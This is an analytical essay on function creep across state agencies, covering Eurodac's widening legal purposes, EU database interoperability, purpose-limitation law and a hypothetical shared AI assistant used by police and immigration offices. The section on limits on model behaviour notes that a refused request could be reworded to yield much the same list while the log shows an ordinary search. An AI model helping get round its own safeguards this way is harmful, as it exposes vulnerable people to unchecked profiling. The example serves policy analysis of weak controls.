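# Function creep when one AI provider serves many arms of the state

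## What function creep is and what a shared provider changes

Function creep is the gradual use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it, often without a fresh decision on whether that is acceptable. People complain of it wherever one institution holds data that others would find useful, as with identity registers, medical files and number-plate cameras. A standard European example is Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, which police later gained the right to search. Function creep can now also happen through government purchasing. A country's army, police and immigration service may buy their software, and increasingly their AI, from the same company, and a use that begins in one agency can then spread to the others even when they keep their files separate.

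### The term and the quarrel over it

Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, set out to define function creep because hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". "Proper activity" can be read as what the system ought to do, as opposed to everything it technically could do. A change is transformative when it turns the system into a different kind of system. For example, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints is transformed when detectives start searching it for burglars, but not when it takes in more asylum seekers. Because the change goes unnoticed, people who would have objected have no chance to.

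The hostile tone of "function creep" is part of how the term is used. Koops notes that "creep" connotes slowness, stealth and uncanniness, and complains that earlier writers never made clear what exactly was wrong. He argues that a series of small steps looks like steady growth and hides a qualitative change. People who call something function creep are demanding the debate that the small steps avoided. *Function creep and privacy*, from the Dutch justice research centre, defines the term more plainly, as adding new functions to a system built for something else or linking systems that have different functions.

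In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as a deviation, because companies build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. Calling each new use an aberration suggests a control over the system that nobody has. Koops proposes regular review, open discussion and a duty to justify or soften any change, and Kornweitz thinks remedies of this sort assume well-meaning operators who can predict what their system will do. The objection is strong for software sold on its adaptability, but the concept of function creep still applies, because a police force that buys an adaptable tool gives the public a reason for buying it, and the public can hold the force to that reason.

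Function creep differs from both misuse and openly legislated change. An officer who looks up a former partner in a police database breaks a clear rule, but the database's purpose stays the same. Function creep also happens without a new decision to change the purpose. A parliament that debates whether police may search asylum fingerprints and votes yes has made that decision, and opponents have had their say, even if they still think the law is bad.

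That distinction gets harder to maintain over decades. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Markus Naarttijärvi traces Swedish law on preventive surveillance, which targets people before anyone suspects them of a particular crime. A 1973 act let the authorities tap the phones of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as suspected members of terrorist organisations but could not send home, usually no more than three people a year. In 1988 a committee held that further exceptions were "out of the question". A 2007 act made further exceptions, and the government pointed to the 1973 rules to argue that this was nothing new. A 2012 act gave agencies access to past phone records, including locations, without requiring any fixed level of suspicion, and let them approve their own requests. Legislators voted in public each time, but they took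 the previous law as their baseline, and Naarttijärvi counts the series as function creep.

He separates function creep from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which protections weaken but the purpose stays the same. When Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained access to cable traffic in 2008, a public outcry led the government to keep the police and the security service from directing the collection. Both got that power in 2013, on condition that they receive nothing about matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 a weaker rule replaced that condition, allowing the agencies to receive the material but not to use it in a criminal investigation.

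### Purpose limitation in European and American law

The legal counterpart to function creep is purpose limitation, the rule that personal data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one unless a law allows it. The general version is in Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which also requires the original purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". A new purpose can differ from the original and still be compatible. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive it is, how the new use could affect them, and safeguards such as encryption. A hospital that used its appointment records to plan staffing would probably pass this test, and one that gave them to immigration officers probably would not.

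The legal commentator Thomas Helbing lists consent, authorisation by statute, and the privileged purposes of archiving, research and statistics as exceptions to the ban. Without one of these, an organisation cannot make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal basis for it, and it risks a fine if it goes ahead.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police use personal data. Article 4(1)(b) repeats the compatibility rule, but Article 4(2) loosens it by letting an authority use data for a different law enforcement purpose if a law authorises this and the processing is necessary and proportionate to the new purpose. The authority does not have to compare the new purpose with the original one, so fingerprints from a burglary inquiry can go to a terrorism unit if both conditions hold. Use outside law enforcement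 needs legal authority under Article 9(1), and the GDPR normally governs it from then on. Article 10 requires that any processing of biometric data to identify a person be strictly necessary. The directive does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, chiefly national security.

These limits bind agencies much more tightly than legislatures. A parliament that wants a new use can pass a law authorising it, and then only the courts can block it, as they sometimes do. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Tele2 that a court or independent authority must approve access to phone records, Sweden moved that power from the police agencies to prosecutors.

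United States law starts from a similar idea but is looser. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record to anyone, including other agencies, without that person's consent. The statute, as reproduced by the U.S. Department of the Interior, counts finger and voice prints and photographs as identifying details. The widest exception to the consent rule is the "routine use", which lets an agency disclose a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". In a decision published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court required that a routine use have a compatible purpose and that the agency have published a notice of it beforehand. The court found that the Department of Homeland Security met both requirements when it gave the Defense Department a report by its inspector general.

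The Act does not define "compatible". In a brief on the exception, the Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) sorts routine uses by how far they are from the original purpose. Sending employee data to a payroll contractor is close to that purpose. Sending Medicare records to the Justice Department for a fraud prosecution is further from it, though still needed to protect the programme's integrity. Disclosures that another federal law requires may have little to do with it. The agency, the White House budget office and the courts decide which uses are compatible.

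Privacy groups think the test has failed. The World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* says it "did not effectively limit disclosures". EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974* says that agencies have exploited the exception to get round the rules on sharing, and that law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from the Act. These are advocates' views, but the structure of the law supports them, since the agency that wants to share data also drafts the notice that permits the sharing. The Act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people in immigration files.

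Both legal systems apply their limits to personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that the limit should also apply to AI models. In a talk at Oxford the same year, they said that neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act covers the reuse of trained models and anonymised training data. A government can therefore move a model between ministries without triggering the rule that would apply to a spreadsheet of names.

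### What agencies share

Records are the obvious thing for agencies to share, and the law handles record sharing best. Agencies can also share a matching engine, software that compares biometric templates, the numerical representations of a fingerprint or face. The engine may search each agency's collection separately, or it may search all of them at once. Linking databases in that second way is called interoperability. In 2006 Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that joining two databases built for two purposes creates a third purpose for which neither was built. According to The Register's *Government ID Card claims deflated*, he also rejected the European Commission's description of interoperability as a technical matter rather than a legal or political one.

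Two agencies can share an application while keeping their files and settings separate, an arrangement known as customer separation. This does not limit the functions that come with the product, some of which may be unintended. *Emergent AI Surveillance (2025)* describes image-search models for police that learn to recognise the same person across pictures, although nobody built them to do so. According to its legal analysis, EU rules on biometric identification probably do not cover this ability, because the models rely on clothing, accessories and body shape, which are not unique to anyone.

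Sometimes organisations have only a supplier in common. The UN's World Food Programme enters the biometric data of aid recipients into a database called SCOPE, and it hired Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence services, to help with logistics. The programme said Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. Kornweitz writes that Red Crescent workers in Syria were still afraid the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and take revenge. This was not function creep in Koops's sense, because no system had changed its activity, but the danger to the workers did not depend on whether any data was shared.

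A general-purpose model, one built for many tasks and customers, brings a different risk. In an invented county, the police and the immigration office subscribe to the same AI assistant, and each keeps its records on its own servers. The police have 400,000 incident reports, written to document burglaries, noise complaints and family disputes. Some mention that a witness had no papers, or that a man begged the officer not to call his employer. At three minutes a report, finding those passages by hand would take 20,000 hours, about twelve years of one person's work, so nobody ever looked. With the assistant, an officer types one sentence asking for every report that suggests someone lacks legal residence, with a summary of each. The police now have a list of possible immigration cases, though no record has left their servers. The immigration office can use the same product to search its interview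 notes for hints of crime.

Purpose limitation still applies to that officer, at least in Europe, but no transfer request, new database or purchase marks the moment the purpose changed. Relins and Birks (2026) give the general reason in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Building a narrow tool, such as a face matcher, took labelled data, specialists and money, and that expense kept the number of systems low enough for regulators and auditors to keep up. With a general-purpose model, they write, the marginal cost of another application is "the cost of writing a prompt". They argue from costs, with examples from British policing, and did not count new uses. Their argument also holds for any general-purpose model, shared or not. When agencies share a provider, a prompt that works for the police also works for the immigration office the same afternoon, and a change to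 the company's terms or features affects both.

### The case for sharing

Separation is still not the right default everywhere. A person registered under two names in two databases will go unnoticed until someone compares the databases, and Mole, Chalstrey and colleagues (2023), in *Digital identity architectures*, treat fraud, whether with a stolen or an invented identity, as a basic weakness that any identity system must withstand. The fingerprints of a lost child or an unidentified disaster victim may be on file with only one agency. Building the same system several times also wastes money. The EU's own linked databases have the stated aim of giving border guards and immigration officials fast and systematic access to information, as summarised in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024). The Law Enforcement Directive limits reuse, but it also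 bars member states from blocking legally required exchanges between police forces on data protection grounds.

Some of the benefits require less access than others, however. To catch a double registration, a system need only report that two files have the same fingerprints, without letting either agency read the other's file. Cost savings, by contrast, favour using one supplier for everything, and Mole and colleagues warn that depending on a single vendor gives that vendor considerable power over the system. They also observe that once an organisation has collected data, outsiders find it hard to constrain how it uses them.

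### Four kinds of limit and four questions

Whatever agencies share, a limit on its use can be a statute, a system design, a contract or a behaviour built into the model. Each kind of limit raises the same questions about who wrote it, who can change it, who would see a breach and who can stop one.

Of these, a statute is the hardest to change quietly, though Sweden's legislators changed theirs repeatedly. Courts and data protection authorities can stop a breach if they learn of it. But the person most affected often cannot alert them, because Articles 13 and 15 of the Law Enforcement Directive let member states delay or withhold information from that person to protect an investigation.

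System design limits what users can do, whatever they intend. One proposal that Kornweitz discusses would make police analytics pause when a use looks incompatible and wait for a human to clear it, though he points out that a pause can itself hurt people, such as those waiting for identity documents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach in China's planned identity layer for AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf. The Ministry of Public Security would hold the person's identity and the State Information Center would hold the link to the agent, so neither could name the owner alone. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations involved in the system, and they concede that a state able to compel both agencies could combine the information and identify the owner.

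A contract between an agency and a provider includes the provider's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions (2024)* observes that these terms vary as much as the AI systems they come with. A government can also bargain them away, for example through an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use the product for any purpose the law permits. The provider can cut a customer off only if it finds out what the customer is doing, and it may not be able to see how an agency uses a system running on the agency's own machines. The people whose records the agency searches are not parties to the contract.

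Limits on model behaviour come from training and from system-level instructions, the standing text that ranks above a user's request. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory results. In some studies explicit values reduced unsafe output, while in others models stayed unsafe despite explicit directives. They warn of a "false sense of control". The provider sets rules that no customer can override, the customer adds its own below them, and neither can fully see the other's. When a model refuses a request, it stops that use immediately, without anyone having to notice it. But if the officer in the invented county asks for people without legal residence and is refused, they might get much the same list by asking for reports that mention missing identity documents, and the log would show an ordinary search.

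## Eurodac: from asylum fingerprints to police and migration control

Eurodac went into service in 2003 and held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2025. Three EU laws have governed it, each allowing more uses than the last. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) set it up to help decide which country must handle an asylum claim. *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) opened it to national police forces and to Europol, the EU's police agency, from July 2015. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), which has applied since 12 June 2026, extends its purpose to migration control in general.

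| | 2000 law (in use 2003–2015) | 2013 law (2015–2026) | 2024 law (from June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Deciding which state handles an asylum claim | The same, plus police investigations | Ten purposes, including asylum, returns, police work and visa checks |
| Who may search | Authorities that each state names for asylum checks | Also national police and Europol | Also visa offices and the units that vet visa-free travellers |
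| Whose data it stores | Asylum applicants; people caught crossing the border irregularly | The same | Also people found staying illegally, rescued at sea or resettled |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Storage | Ten years for applicants, two years for border-crossers | Ten years for applicants, 18 months for border-crossers | Ten years for applicants, five years for most others |
| Biometrics | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |

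### A database for one convention

The 2000 law served the Dublin Convention, a 1990 agreement that makes one member state responsible for each asylum claim, often the country where the applicant first entered the EU. If Greek border guards fingerprint a man who has crossed from Turkey without papers, and he applies for asylum in Germany a year later, Germany sends his prints to Eurodac. The system reports a match, and Germany can ask Greece to take over the claim. Eurodac needed very little information for this. It recorded the prints of all ten fingers, the person's sex, the country, some dates and a reference number, but no name.

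The law also allowed Eurodac to compare a border-crosser's prints only with those of people who applied for asylum later. If police found someone living in a country without permission, the state could check whether that person had claimed asylum elsewhere, but Eurodac erased the prints afterwards. Once a country recognised an applicant as a refugee, Eurodac blocked the record, and any search that matched it returned a negative result. Member states had to penalise any use of the data contrary to the Dublin purpose.

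According to the European Commission, the European Parliament asked for the regulation's title to mention the Dublin Convention, to stress that Eurodac served only that convention, and the Commission agreed. Member states had first drafted a system for asylum applicants, but by then a separate protocol had extended the plan to border-crossers. EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation, records that ministers put that protocol on hold in March 1999, and the 2000 law then covered both groups.

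### Police access and its conditions

The main change in the 2013 law was to let police search Eurodac. In a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law, legislators called police access "a change of the original purpose of Eurodac" and acknowledged that it interfered with the right to private life. The law kept the minimum age and the ten-year storage period, and shortened storage for border-crossers.

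The 2013 law also reduced the protection of refugees' records. It replaced the original block on those records, which the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2024) describes as transitional, and let police search a refugee's prints for three years after the grant of protection. After that, Eurodac blocked the record for police and returned a negative result, although asylum authorities could still match it.

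Under the 2013 law, police could search Eurodac only after searches of other databases had failed to identify the person. A detective in Vienna with a fingerprint from a murder scene, for example, first had to search Austria's own fingerprint databases, then those of the other member states, and then, where its rules allowed, the Visa Information System, which holds data on visa applicants. She could skip the other states' databases if she gave reasonable grounds in her request for thinking they would not help.

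The crime also had to be serious enough. The law allows searches for terrorism and for offences on the EU's list for the European arrest warrant that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. That list is broader than the word "serious" suggests, since it includes fraud and forging official documents as well as murder and human trafficking. The search had to concern a specific case, and the detective needed reasonable grounds to expect that it would contribute substantially. A well-founded suspicion that the killer or the victim had applied for asylum would meet that last requirement.

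She then sent her reasons to a verifying authority, the only body that could forward the request. This authority checks that the request meets the conditions and takes no instructions from investigators, but it must itself be a law enforcement body and can belong to the same organisation as the detective. This is a weaker safeguard than the outside approval that the Tele2 ruling required for phone records. In an emergency, the verifying authority may forward the request at once and check it afterwards. If it then finds the search unjustified, everyone who received the data must erase it.

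The 2024 law keeps the verifying authority and the list of offences but loosens many of the other conditions. Police must still search the national databases and, in most cases, those of other states, but a match there no longer bars them from searching Eurodac. Legislators made this change because some suspects use several identities. Checking the visa database is now optional. Police can skip the earlier searches if the common identity repository, a shared store of identity data from several EU systems, has already indicated that the person has a Eurodac record. They can also search by name or document number, without a fingerprint. They can search refugees' records until Eurodac erases them, up to ten years after the asylum authorities submitted them. Europol may still search only when its other databases have failed to identify the person.

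The 2013 law barred agencies "exclusively responsible for intelligence relating to national security" from searching Eurodac. The corresponding article of the 2024 law omits this ban, and no recital explains why. To search the database, an agency must still be responsible for preventing, detecting or investigating terrorism or other serious crime, which rules out a purely foreign spy service but perhaps not a domestic security service.

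Several bodies could detect an improper search. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs Eurodac, logs the purpose and time of every operation and the people responsible. Under the 2024 law, an independent body must audit police use in each country every year and examine a sample of the requests. National data protection authorities monitor police searches, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, monitors Europol and eu-LISA. Police may use what they find only for the case that prompted the search, and must delete it after a month unless it is still needed for that case.

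### Migration control

Eurodac's new uses went beyond policing. The 2024 law lists ten purposes for the database, including controlling irregular immigration, identifying people staying illegally, supporting visa and travel checks, and producing statistics. Legislators explained that member states had trouble identifying people they wanted to deport. The governments had already endorsed using Eurodac for returns in October 2015, within months of police gaining access.

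The new rules for people found staying illegally affect more people than police access does. In 2025 member states sent Eurodac 283,879 sets of fingerprints from this group, which the system compared with asylum records but did not store. The 2024 law makes these checks compulsory and requires Eurodac to keep the data for five years. At the 2025 rate, that would add about 1.4 million records over five years, although some people would appear more than once.

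The records also contain far more data. An entry can now include a name, date and place of birth, nationality, a facial image and a colour scan of an identity document, and can show that an asylum application failed. A state can also add a security flag, but only if the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear signs of involvement in terrorism or a listed offence. Eurodac links all the records of the same person, so it can count applicants as well as applications.

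Children enter the database from the age of six. Legislators justified this by the need to trace missing children and reunite families. The law forbids force but allows "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort where national or EU law permits it. Police may use the data against a child under 14 only if they have additional grounds to think it necessary for investigating an offence the child is suspected of committing.

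Member states are collecting facial images before anyone has established that Eurodac can match them reliably. eu-LISA has until 12 June 2027 to study whether facial recognition would work in the system, including on minors, and the software must be added within a year of the study's end. Until then, Eurodac stores the image and shows it to a member state that gets a fingerprint match.

The 2024 law also weakens a protection for asylum seekers against the governments they fled. The 2013 recitals called for a ban on passing Eurodac data to countries outside the Dublin system, to keep it from those governments. The new law keeps the ban but makes an exception for identifying someone whom a state wants to return. The state that entered the data must agree, and nobody may disclose that the person applied for asylum, though a government that receives an inquiry from a deporting state may guess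 it.

### What the search figures can settle

Police searches were rare in 2025. eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* counts 362 by national police and 741 by Europol, together about one in a thousand of the 1,142,263 sets of fingerprints sent to the system that year. National police searches had fallen by 57% and Europol's by 34%, which implies roughly 840 and 1,120 searches in 2024. By comparison, new asylum applications in 2025 produced 210,471 matches with earlier applications in another country, and checks on people staying illegally produced another 130,296 matches.

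About three quarters of the police and Europol searches, 844 of them, used marks from objects or surfaces, such as those at a crime scene. The others used full prints taken from a person. A search with full prints returns a match or no match, whereas a search with a crime-scene mark returns a list of the most likely candidates. An expert then has to examine that list, so a hit counted from a mark may be only a lead.

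The European Commission had argued in 2005 that security authorities could have access in well-defined cases, when they had a substantiated suspicion that a serious offender had applied for asylum. It said the threshold must always be significantly higher than for a criminal database, because Eurodac holds data on people with clean records. The 2013 recitals repeated this and added, in support of access, that police needed the fullest possible information and that a fingerprint at a crime scene is sometimes the only evidence.

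Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected to police access to Eurodac in an opinion of September 2012. He accepted that the database could be useful to police, but held that the Commission's evidence was too thin and too old to show that access was necessary. Member states could already check one another's police fingerprint files. He asked for a new impact assessment with solid statistics, especially because asylum seekers are a vulnerable group.

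Most searches start from crime-scene marks, as the recitals predicted, and 1,103 a year does not suggest the mass trawling that the law forbids. But 362 police searches come to about a dozen for each of the 31 countries that use Eurodac, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that police access is essential. Low use could also mean that the conditions for access were too strict. The 2024 legislators seem to have thought so, since they wanted "broader and simpler access" for police. Search counts cannot show whether police seldom need Eurodac or cannot easily get access to it. The number of crimes solved would help more, since a single search that identifies a murderer may matter a great deal. The 2024 law requires member states to report successful identifications every two years, but Hustinx wanted such evidence before police got access.

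The figures do not address his concern about singling out asylum seekers. However few detectives search Eurodac, they can look for an asylum seeker's prints there, while a citizen with a clean record is usually in no fingerprint database they could search. The pool of searchable records will also change. eu-LISA reports 1,626,241 blocked data sets in 2025, which are records of people granted protection that police searches could not match, but the 2024 law has no such block.

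The supervisor's office commented again in September 2016, while the 2024 law was in preparation. It warned that widening Eurodac's scope raised concerns about purpose limitation, and asked the Commission to assess whether facial images were needed. Search figures cannot show whether they are needed either, because nobody has yet searched Eurodac by face.

### Whether a vote can be function creep

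On one view, none of this is function creep, since the legislators of 2013 openly wrote the change into the law and Hustinx objected before the vote. The law set conditions and required audits, and eu-LISA publishes the number of searches every year. The 2024 law also requires officials to tell people, when taking their fingerprints, that police may search the prints. If function creep includes decisions like this, the term applies to any new use a critic dislikes and no longer distinguishes changes that escaped debate.

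Critics can reply that the people affected had no part in the debate or the public vote. Asylum seekers cannot vote in the countries that receive them, and they cannot refuse to give fingerprints without harming their claim. Someone who applied in 2010 gave prints under a law that allowed no police searches, but those prints would normally still have been on file when such searches began in 2015.

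I think a better argument is that the conditions that made police access acceptable in 2013 did not last. It fits the texts most closely and needs no claim about consent.

Legislators defended police access partly by pointing to its strict limits, but the 2024 law removed several of them: the rule that a match elsewhere ended the search, the restriction to fingerprints, and the three-year cut-off for refugees. A member of parliament who accepted police access in 2013 because of those limits did not agree to the access police have now. The 2013 recitals called police access a change of purpose, while the 2024 law calls it "a further development to the original purpose of Eurodac". Naarttijärvi found the same drift in Swedish surveillance law.

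The 2013 vote alone does not meet Koops's definition, because nobody could have missed it. The series of laws comes closer, because although anyone could read the 2024 text, readers had to compare it with the old one article by article to see how far the conditions had loosened. The removal of the sentence limiting intelligence agencies fits the definition best, since legislators gave no reason for it that anyone could dispute.

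## The EU interoperability system: one search across border, visa, asylum and police records

Eurodac is one of six large databases that the EU is linking so that officials can search them together. Two laws of May 2019 require this. *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* covers borders and visas, and Regulation (EU) 2019/818 covers police cooperation, asylum and migration. Both set up the same four shared parts: a search portal, a biometric matching service, an identity repository and a detector of multiple identities. eu-LISA, the agency that runs Eurodac, develops and operates all four.

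### Six databases and four shared parts

Besides Eurodac, the laws cover five other systems. The Entry/Exit System records when and where non-EU visitors on short stays cross the external border and calculates how long they may stay. The Visa Information System holds visa applications. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will hold applications for the online permit that visa-exempt visitors will need. The Schengen Information System holds alerts, for example on people who are wanted, missing or barred from entry. ECRIS-TCN is an index that shows which member states hold records of a non-EU citizen's criminal convictions.

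| Database | Search portal | Matching service | Identity repository | Multiple-identity detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry/Exit System | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visa Information System | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ETIAS | Yes | No, as it holds no biometrics | Yes | Yes |
| Eurodac | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schengen Information System | Yes | Yes, except palm prints and DNA | No | Yes |
| ECRIS-TCN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

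Europol's data and two Interpol databases of travel documents connect to the portal only.

**The European search portal** sends one query, such as a name or a set of fingerprints, to all the databases at once, but a border guard does not get everything back. eu-LISA and the member states write a profile for each category of user, which sets the fields they can search with, the databases they can query and the data they receive. If a user has no right to see a database, the portal must not reveal whether that database holds anything on the person. The Commission lays down the technical details of the profiles, and eu-LISA reviews the profiles at least once a year. A mistake in a profile could give a whole category of officials too much data in every country that uses it.

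eu-LISA logs which country or agency made each query, with which profile, when, and in which databases. Each country logs the queries of its own staff. Both sets of logs can serve only for data protection checks and security, and both disappear after a year unless an inquiry has already begun. The data protection authorities that watch over Eurodac supervise these searches too.

**The shared biometric matching service** compares fingerprints and faces. Several of the databases used to have their own matching software. The service puts their biometric templates in one place, "logically separated", meaning that each template is labelled with the database it came from and points to the record there. The law requires the templates to be made by a method that nobody can reverse to recover the fingerprint or face. The shared location is the important change for function creep, because a search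 across all the databases used to take engineering work, and once the templates are in one engine, only the access rules prevent it.

**The common identity repository** holds a file on each person registered in any of the five databases that feed it. The file contains the person's fingerprints, facial image, travel document data, and details such as name and date of birth. Entry dates, visa decisions and asylum histories stay in the original databases. The repository stores the identity data in place of the original databases, and deletes it when the original database's storage period ends.

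**The multiple-identity detector** runs when an official creates or updates a record, and checks whether the same person appears elsewhere under the same name or another one. Suppose a woman applied for a visa under her maiden name and later enters on a passport in her married name. Her fingerprints match but her surnames differ, so the system creates a yellow link, which an official has to resolve. At a border, the official must let her explain and should finish within 12 hours where possible. Her case should end in a white link, which means one person with legitimately different details. A green link means two different people, and a red link means that someone is using an identity or a document without justification.

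Only authorities with access to both linked databases can see white and green links. Any authority with access to at least one of the databases can see a red link and the names of the databases it joins, and can consult the linked identity data to combat identity fraud. An official who can search only visa records may therefore learn that an applicant also appears in ECRIS-TCN, which lists only people with convictions. By law, a red link cannot by itself have legal consequences for the person, and the authority must tell them about it in writing unless that would endanger security or an investigation.

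### One traveller, from the border to a police case

Ana, an invented Brazilian tourist, needs no visa for a short stay. When she lands, the border guard scans her passport, photographs her face and takes four fingerprints from her right hand. The guard sees her identity, any earlier entries and refusals, and the result of a search for alerts. Before the Entry/Exit System, the guard would have searched for alerts and stamped the passport. No EU database would have recorded the visit, and an official checking whether she had overstayed would have had to read the stamps.

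Software then turns her face and fingerprints into templates, which go to the matching service. No official looks at them. Her images, name and passport details go to the identity repository, and the date and place of entry stay in the Entry/Exit System. Once the detector is running, her registration will also trigger a comparison with the other databases. If she had once claimed asylum under another name, the comparison would reveal it at the airport. With separate systems, it would have come to light only if someone had a reason and a right to search Eurodac.

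Three weeks later two police officers stop her in the street, and her passport is at the hotel. Article 20 of the regulation lets them take her fingerprints and search the repository, if their country has passed a law allowing it. That national law must name the police authorities concerned, state the purposes and set the conditions. Police may make such a search when:

- the person has no credible identity document;
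- there are doubts about the details given, the document, or whether the document belongs to its holder;
- the person cannot or will not cooperate.

Police need not suspect a person of any crime to run a search on her fingerprints. They must take the fingerprints in her presence and may use the search only to identify her. Children under 12 are exempt unless a search is in their best interests.

If the search succeeds, the officers see who she is. The article gives them access to all the data the repository holds on her, including her facial image, although a recital refers to identity and travel document data. The reply does not show which database the data came from or when she entered, so the officers cannot tell whether she is a tourist, an asylum seeker or a person with a conviction. But almost everyone in the repository is a foreigner, so they can infer from a match that she is one,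 and her file includes her nationality. An officer who also has immigration powers may then search the Entry/Exit System to find out whether she has overstayed.

Ordinary police would have learned much less from separate databases. The Visa Information System holds no record of a visa-exempt tourist, and the Schengen Information System would have shown her only if a country had issued an alert. The Entry/Exit System on its own is for border and immigration authorities, and police can search it only for terrorism and serious crime. The officers would have had to go to the hotel with her or phone her consulate.

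The following month a guest is killed in that hotel, and a detective finds a fingerprint in the room. Under Article 22, in a specific case of terrorism or serious crime, the detective may search the repository to see whether the person has a record in the Entry/Exit System, the Visa Information System, ETIAS or Eurodac, if there are reasonable grounds to believe the search will help. The result names the database and gives no personal details. The detective then has to request full access to at least one of the databases named, under that database's own rules, or record in the case file why not. Previously, the detective would have had to guess which database to search and apply to them one at a time, which legislators said caused "delays and inefficiencies".

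Even the name of a database can reveal something about a person. A result naming the Entry/Exit System shows only that Ana crossed a border, but one naming Eurodac would suggest that she had sought asylum or been found without papers. Article 22 does not require anyone outside the investigation to approve this first search. Independent supervisory authorities check the logs afterwards, at least every six months.

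### A worked example of false matches

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System. When the system searches all its records for one person's fingerprints, it must miss fewer than 1.5% of the people who are registered, at a setting where 0.1% of searches produce a false match. When it uses face and fingerprints together, the limit for misses falls to 1%. The decision defines the false-match figure as a share of returned matches, but its test method measures a share of searches, because it removes the traveller's own templates, searches the rest and counts anything returned as false. The example below uses the share of searches.

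In a hypothetical example, police take fingerprints from 10,000 people in the street, 1,000 of whom are in the repository. With error rates at their limits, the search finds 985 of the 1,000 and misses 15. It also wrongly matches 9 of the other 9,000 people to a stranger's file, so fewer than 1% of matches are wrong.

Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 are in the repository. The search finds 98 or 99 of them, and about 10 of the other 9,900 people match a stranger. The software is as accurate as before, but one match in eleven is now wrong. Matches become less reliable as police stop a broader range of people, because a smaller share of them are in the repository. A citizen who left his wallet at home could appear on the officer's screen as a foreigner with a different name. An officer who compares the photograph in the file with the man in front of him should catch many of these errors.

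Registration at the border raises the same problem on a larger scale. If a million visitors who are in none of the databases register, up to 1,000 could match someone else. These matches would usually produce yellow links because the names in the files would differ. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take officials about 330 hours, which is modest for a whole continent, but the delay could cause some travellers to miss connecting flights.

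On later visits the check is simpler, because it compares the visitor only with her own file. The limits for this check allow up to 50 in 10,000 genuine visitors to fail by fingerprint and up to 100 in 10,000 to fail by face.

All these figures are upper limits, and the real error rates may be much lower. eu-LISA must measure them at least monthly. But the limits were written for the Entry/Exit System, which takes fingerprints on modern scanners. The matching service also handles older prints from other databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor's comments on the service, *Formelle Bemerkungen des EDSB zur Durchführungsverordnung der Kommission zur Festlegung von Leistungsanforderungen* (2021), note that eu-LISA has three years from the start of operations to assess whether the same accuracy values must apply throughout. That period ends in May 2028. The supervisor wanted the Commission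 to help evaluate and approve the values eu-LISA proposes, because changing them affects how every member state works. It also asked for the logs to be protected against tampering.

### Objections and replies

The supervisor made its main objection earlier, in an April 2018 opinion on the draft laws. It called interoperability primarily a political choice, and warned that the decision would be a "point of no return" for how the EU's databases work and how the EU interprets its data protection principles. Peter Hustinx had also described interoperability as primarily a political choice when he was supervisor in 2006.

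The Commission's draft would have let police search the repository during street identity checks with few further conditions. In the same opinion, the supervisor called fighting irregular migration and contributing to security too broad as purposes for these searches, and wanted them confined to people whom police could not identify otherwise. Legislators partly agreed and added the list of circumstances in Article 20, but they kept the broad purposes, from which each member state chooses when it writes its own law.

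Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors EU policing and migration policy, took up the phrase "point of no return" in a 2018 analysis by its director, Tony Bunyan. He warned of a centralised EU state database that would absorb future systems as well as existing ones. The warning about centralisation overstates what the law allows, since officials still see only what their access profiles permit. The prediction about future systems has held up better. Under a law known as Prüm II, the EU is building a router that will let police forces search one another's national collections of facial images. It plans to connect the router to the shared matching service in 2027.

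Legal scholars have focused on equality and purpose limitation. Niovi Vavoula, who works on EU immigration databases, asked in the title of a 2020 article whether interoperability was the "deathblow" to the privacy and data protection rights of foreigners. A central complaint is that police can use the repository for identity checks, although nobody collected the data for that purpose. Another is that the burden falls only on foreigners. Legislators justified leaving citizens out by saying that member states have efficient ways to identify their own citizens and registered residents. But an officer cannot see a person's citizenship, and a tool that works only on foreigners gives police a reason to stop people who look foreign. The regulation requires member states to "take into account the need to avoid any discrimination" and leaves the safeguards to them.

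In reply, legislators pointed out that the shared parts store no new personal data except links between records, and that officials use the portal within their existing access rights. They considered merely naming the database that holds a person's data "a very limited interference" with data protection. They accepted that the new processing interferes with fundamental rights, but argued that the aims of the original databases justify it, because border control, asylum and visas all depend on knowing who someone is.

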